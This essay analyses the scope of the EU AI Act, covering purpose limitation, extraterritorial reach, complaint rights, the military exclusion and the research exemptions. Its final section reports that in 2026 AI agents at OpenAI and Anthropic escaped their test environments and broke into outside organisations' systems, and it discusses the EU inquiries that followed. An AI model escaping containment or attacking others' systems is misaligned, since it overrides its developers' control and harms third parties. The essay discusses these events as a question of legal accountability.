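Ruschemeier later developed her own answer with the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) and *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who collects personal data must state a purpose and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would extend this principle to trained models, so that whoever trains a model would have to define its purpose and could use the model only for that purpose.

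The proposal addresses a gap in the rules on using models after training. Suppose a clinic trains a model on recordings of its patients to detect signs of mental illness in speech. The finished model may contain no personal data, and the GDPR would then not restrict what the clinic does with the model itself. The clinic could pass it to a firm that screens job applicants. Under the final Act, that firm could generally use the model for screening if it met the high-risk requirements. Purpose limitation would prohibit that use. The proposal is therefore compatible with Ruschemeier's criticism of the draft, under which a system's stated purpose determined which duties applied but did not stop anyone from using the system for something else.

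General-purpose models are hard to sort by intended purpose. Their developers train them without a particular task in mind, and much of their value comes from uses nobody planned. A purpose such as "processing language" would limit almost nothing, while a narrow one would rule out a general-purpose product. Ruschemeier noted a similar difficulty in her 2023 article, writing that the GDPR's purpose limitation is already hard to apply to predictive analytics.

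The proposal is much more convincing for models with one task, such as the clinic's. To work for general models, it would probably have to list forbidden uses instead of permitted ones, and bind everyone who later obtains the model. The Commission's draft guidelines already encourage makers to write such exclusions. But under the Act, an employer who ignores an exclusion takes on the provider's duties and, after meeting them, may keep using the model to rank applicants.

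## Which people, places and activities did the draft cover or exclude?

Many companies that develop AI systems are outside the EU, so the duties of providers and users mattered only if the law could reach them. Article 2(1) of the draft Act covered three groups:

- providers, wherever established, who placed AI systems on the market or put them into service in the EU;
- users located in the EU;
- providers and users in other countries, if someone used the output of their system in the EU.

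In the draft, "user" meant a professional user, so someone who asked a chatbot to plan a holiday had no duties. The draft also left AI in cars, trains and aircraft almost entirely to the safety laws for those products, an exclusion Ruschemeier does not discuss.

### Reach beyond the EU's borders

The third group, providers and users outside the EU whose systems' output is used in the EU, is the unusual one. Suppose a Spanish retailer pays a firm in India to shortlist job applicants. The firm runs the CVs through its own ranking software in India and sends back ten names. Nobody has sold or run the software in the EU, but the retailer uses its output in Spain, so the draft would have applied to the Indian firm as the provider and user of a high-risk system. Recital 11 of the draft describes this kind of outsourcing. The Commission wanted to stop companies from avoiding the law by sending data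 abroad and taking back only the result.

Ruschemeier calls this approach "aterritorial", meaning that the draft applied according to where the system was and where people used its output, rather than extending EU law to particular foreign territories. It therefore indirectly regulated what foreign companies did at home. She compares it with the GDPR, which also applies to some companies with no office in the EU. The word is a little too strong, because all three parts of Article 2(1) refer to the EU, and the second depends only on where the user is.

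Ruschemeier approves of this reach because AI is used across national borders. Without it, a foreign provider could compete with EU firms while avoiding the duties those firms had to meet. Her approval is consistent with her criticism of the definition of AI, since in both cases she wants the law's scope to depend on the effects on people.

She does not discuss the difficulties, one of which is that a foreign firm may not know where its output will be used. If a client of a Canadian consultancy forwards an AI-generated credit assessment to a bank in Lisbon, the law could apply to the consultancy even though it never dealt with anyone in Europe. The final Act still covers output that "is used in the Union", but its recital 22 refers to output *intended* for use there. A court that followed the recital would probably find that the Act does not apply to the consultancy.

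The draft could also have been hard to enforce against foreign providers. It required them to appoint a representative in the EU before making a system available on the EU market, unless they had an importer. The Indian firm never makes its software available there, so an authority might have found nobody in the EU to pursue except the Spanish retailer.

Parliament and the Council kept the three groups. The current text, *Article 2 Scope*, also covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, importers, distributors and product manufacturers. Like the draft, it exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states. The exemption now applies only if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

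### People affected by a system

The current text also adds "affected persons that are located in the Union", who had no legal role in the draft. Ruschemeier points out that they could not use the draft to contest a decision, seek redress or complain, and that the public and civil society groups had no right to information or participation.

Article 85 of the final Act lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply, if they have grounds to believe someone has broken the Act. A rights group can therefore complain without finding a victim. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its inspections. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must tell the complainant the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if the authority does not deal with the complaint.

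Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. For example, a job applicant rejected on the basis of a ranking program can ask the employer what part the program played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers all the high-risk uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer has to explain the decision but does not have to reconsider it. The right may have little effect before December 2027, when the high-risk rules for these uses start to apply.

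Civil society groups also gained seats on a forum that advises the Commission. The final Act amended the EU's directive on representative actions so that approved organisations can sue on behalf of consumers when a company breaks the Act. But the Act still doesn't require a public authority to consult anyone outside government before it starts using a high-risk system.

The Act also does not provide compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for a liability law. Ruschemeier was therefore right about the draft, and the final Act only partly meets her objection, because people can now complain and ask for reasons but have no right under the Act to have the decision changed.

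### Military AI

Ruschemeier also objects that the draft excluded AI "developed exclusively for military purposes" without defining "exclusively". She argues that the draft ignored dual use, although the same AI can easily serve both civilian and military purposes. For example, software that recognises people in drone footage can help find earthquake survivors or enemy soldiers.

Article 2(3) of the draft excluded systems "developed *or used* exclusively for military purposes", but Ruschemeier's quotation omits "or used". Those words created a further ambiguity. If an army bought civilian drone software, it was unclear whether the exclusion covered only the army's copy or depended on how all the other customers used theirs.

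The final Act still does not define "exclusively", but it handles dual use fairly well by tying the exclusion to particular activities. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply "where and in so far" as someone markets or uses a system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24 addresses mixed cases. An army's use of civilian software is outside the Act, but the maker's civilian sales are still covered. If a fire brigade borrows the army's software, the Act applies to that use, and the fire brigade must ensure the system complies. A provider that sells one product for both military and civilian purposes must also comply.

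However, the lawmakers also added national security, which makes the exclusion much wider. Ruschemeier mentioned this addition but did not treat it as a problem in itself, though it is arguably more serious than the missing definition. The Act covers police who use facial recognition in a railway station to find a suspect, but it does not cover an intelligence service, or a private contractor working for one, that uses the same cameras and software for national security, even though people walking past cannot tell the two uses apart.

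Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is the more suitable framework for military AI, and the national security exclusion on the ground that national security is each member state's responsibility. Both reasons concern who should make the rules and do not guarantee that anyone will make them.

### Research and open-source code

Ruschemeier makes two statements about research that seem to conflict. When discussing whom the draft covers, she writes that research on AI appears to be outside it, but at the end of the article she objects that the draft has no exception for research.

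The draft applied when someone placed a system on the market, put it into service or used it professionally. A university team that trained a model, measured its errors and wrote a paper arguably did none of these things and so was not covered. But no provision exempted research as such, so if the team then passed its system on to others, it could not rely on its scientific purpose as a defence.

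Developers could easily come under the draft Act by accident, because a developer could be a provider even if it gave the system away, and "putting into service" included supplying a system for one's own use. Ruschemeier was most concerned about academics who work with a company and publish the resulting model, because an authority might treat them as providers. She was also concerned about open-source software, which anyone may use, study and change. She argued that the whole research system would suffer if every open-source release counted as placing software on the market and required a conformity assessment.

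The danger was real but smaller than this suggests. Only high-risk systems needed a conformity assessment, and most research code is not intended for any purpose listed in Annex III. The draft also defined making a system available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university that posts code alongside a paper can often argue that it is not acting commercially. The difficult cases were tools for sensitive uses, such as marking exams or predicting reoffending, especially if a company had helped fund them.

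Ruschemeier contrasts the draft with Article 89 of the GDPR, which lets lawmakers relax some of people's rights over their data for research. The GDPR otherwise still applies, so Article 89 is not a general exemption either. The final Act goes further, with three separate rules.

| Provision of the final Act | What it exempts | Where the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models, including their output, that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development | When they serve any other purpose |
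| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service | At market release or entry into service; it never covers testing in real-world conditions |
| Article 2(12) | Systems released under free and open-source licences | If the system is high-risk, or falls under the bans or the transparency duties |

Suppose a university group builds a program that marks school essays. While the group trains the program and tests it in the laboratory, Article 2(8) applies. If it then uses the program only to study why human markers disagree, it can rely on Article 2(6). But a trial with real pupils would count as real-world testing. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this means temporary testing with human participants outside the laboratory, and that the authorities must approve it first.

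If the group offers the program to schools under an open-source licence, Article 2(12) does not exempt the program, because marking exams is a high-risk use. Whether the program is exempt is less clear if the group posts it online only so that other researchers can check the results, because the group's purpose is scientific but it cannot control who downloads the program. Recital 103 helps the group a little, since under it making AI components available in an open repository does not in itself count as making money from them.

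*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the law has a gap. Lawmakers promised not to interfere with science, but overlooked that researchers routinely publish code and models with their papers on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Researchers who present their work at the main machine learning conferences may therefore still be liable. Ruschemeier was concerned because the draft had no research exemption. The final law has one, but the concern remains valid for some published models.

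### The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Ruschemeier had universities in mind, but companies also do research, and they were the first to seriously test the exemption. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

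Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

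Several lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because the breaches happened during testing and before the companies had released the models in the EU. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not cover development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. He thought it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

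An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of the Hugging Face breach, which also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The lawyers have the better argument on the wording. A company loses the protection of Article 2(8) when it releases a system or model, puts it into service or tests it in real-world conditions, but not when it merely affects the EU market. Real-world testing comes closest, but the Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and breaking into another company was presumably not the intended purpose. The "aterritorial" rule that Ruschemeier praised doesn't help much either, because it applies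 when someone uses a system's output in the EU, and a company whose servers an agent attacks isn't using anything.

The Commission may do better to look at how the companies used their models internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) under which the Act covers AI that a company uses only in-house. Apollo Research therefore reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. It accepts that the Act's coverage of general-purpose models is less certain, because for them Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market, which is hard to apply to a model that never leaves the company.

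Recital 97 offers some support for the wider reading. According to the law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a model for purely internal use is normally outside the Act, unless it is essential for providing a product or service or it affects the rights of individuals. A breach that exposed customers' personal data could well affect their rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that unreleased models may be covered, and points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. It is harder to call everything that model did testing if OpenAI's staff were already using it for their ordinary work, but if they had only ever run it in experiments, Article 2(8) is still an obstacle for the Commission.

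Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) summarised the report for The Next Web in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory would be strongest if the company had already released the model in the EU, because the company's duty to assess the risks would then have begun. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.
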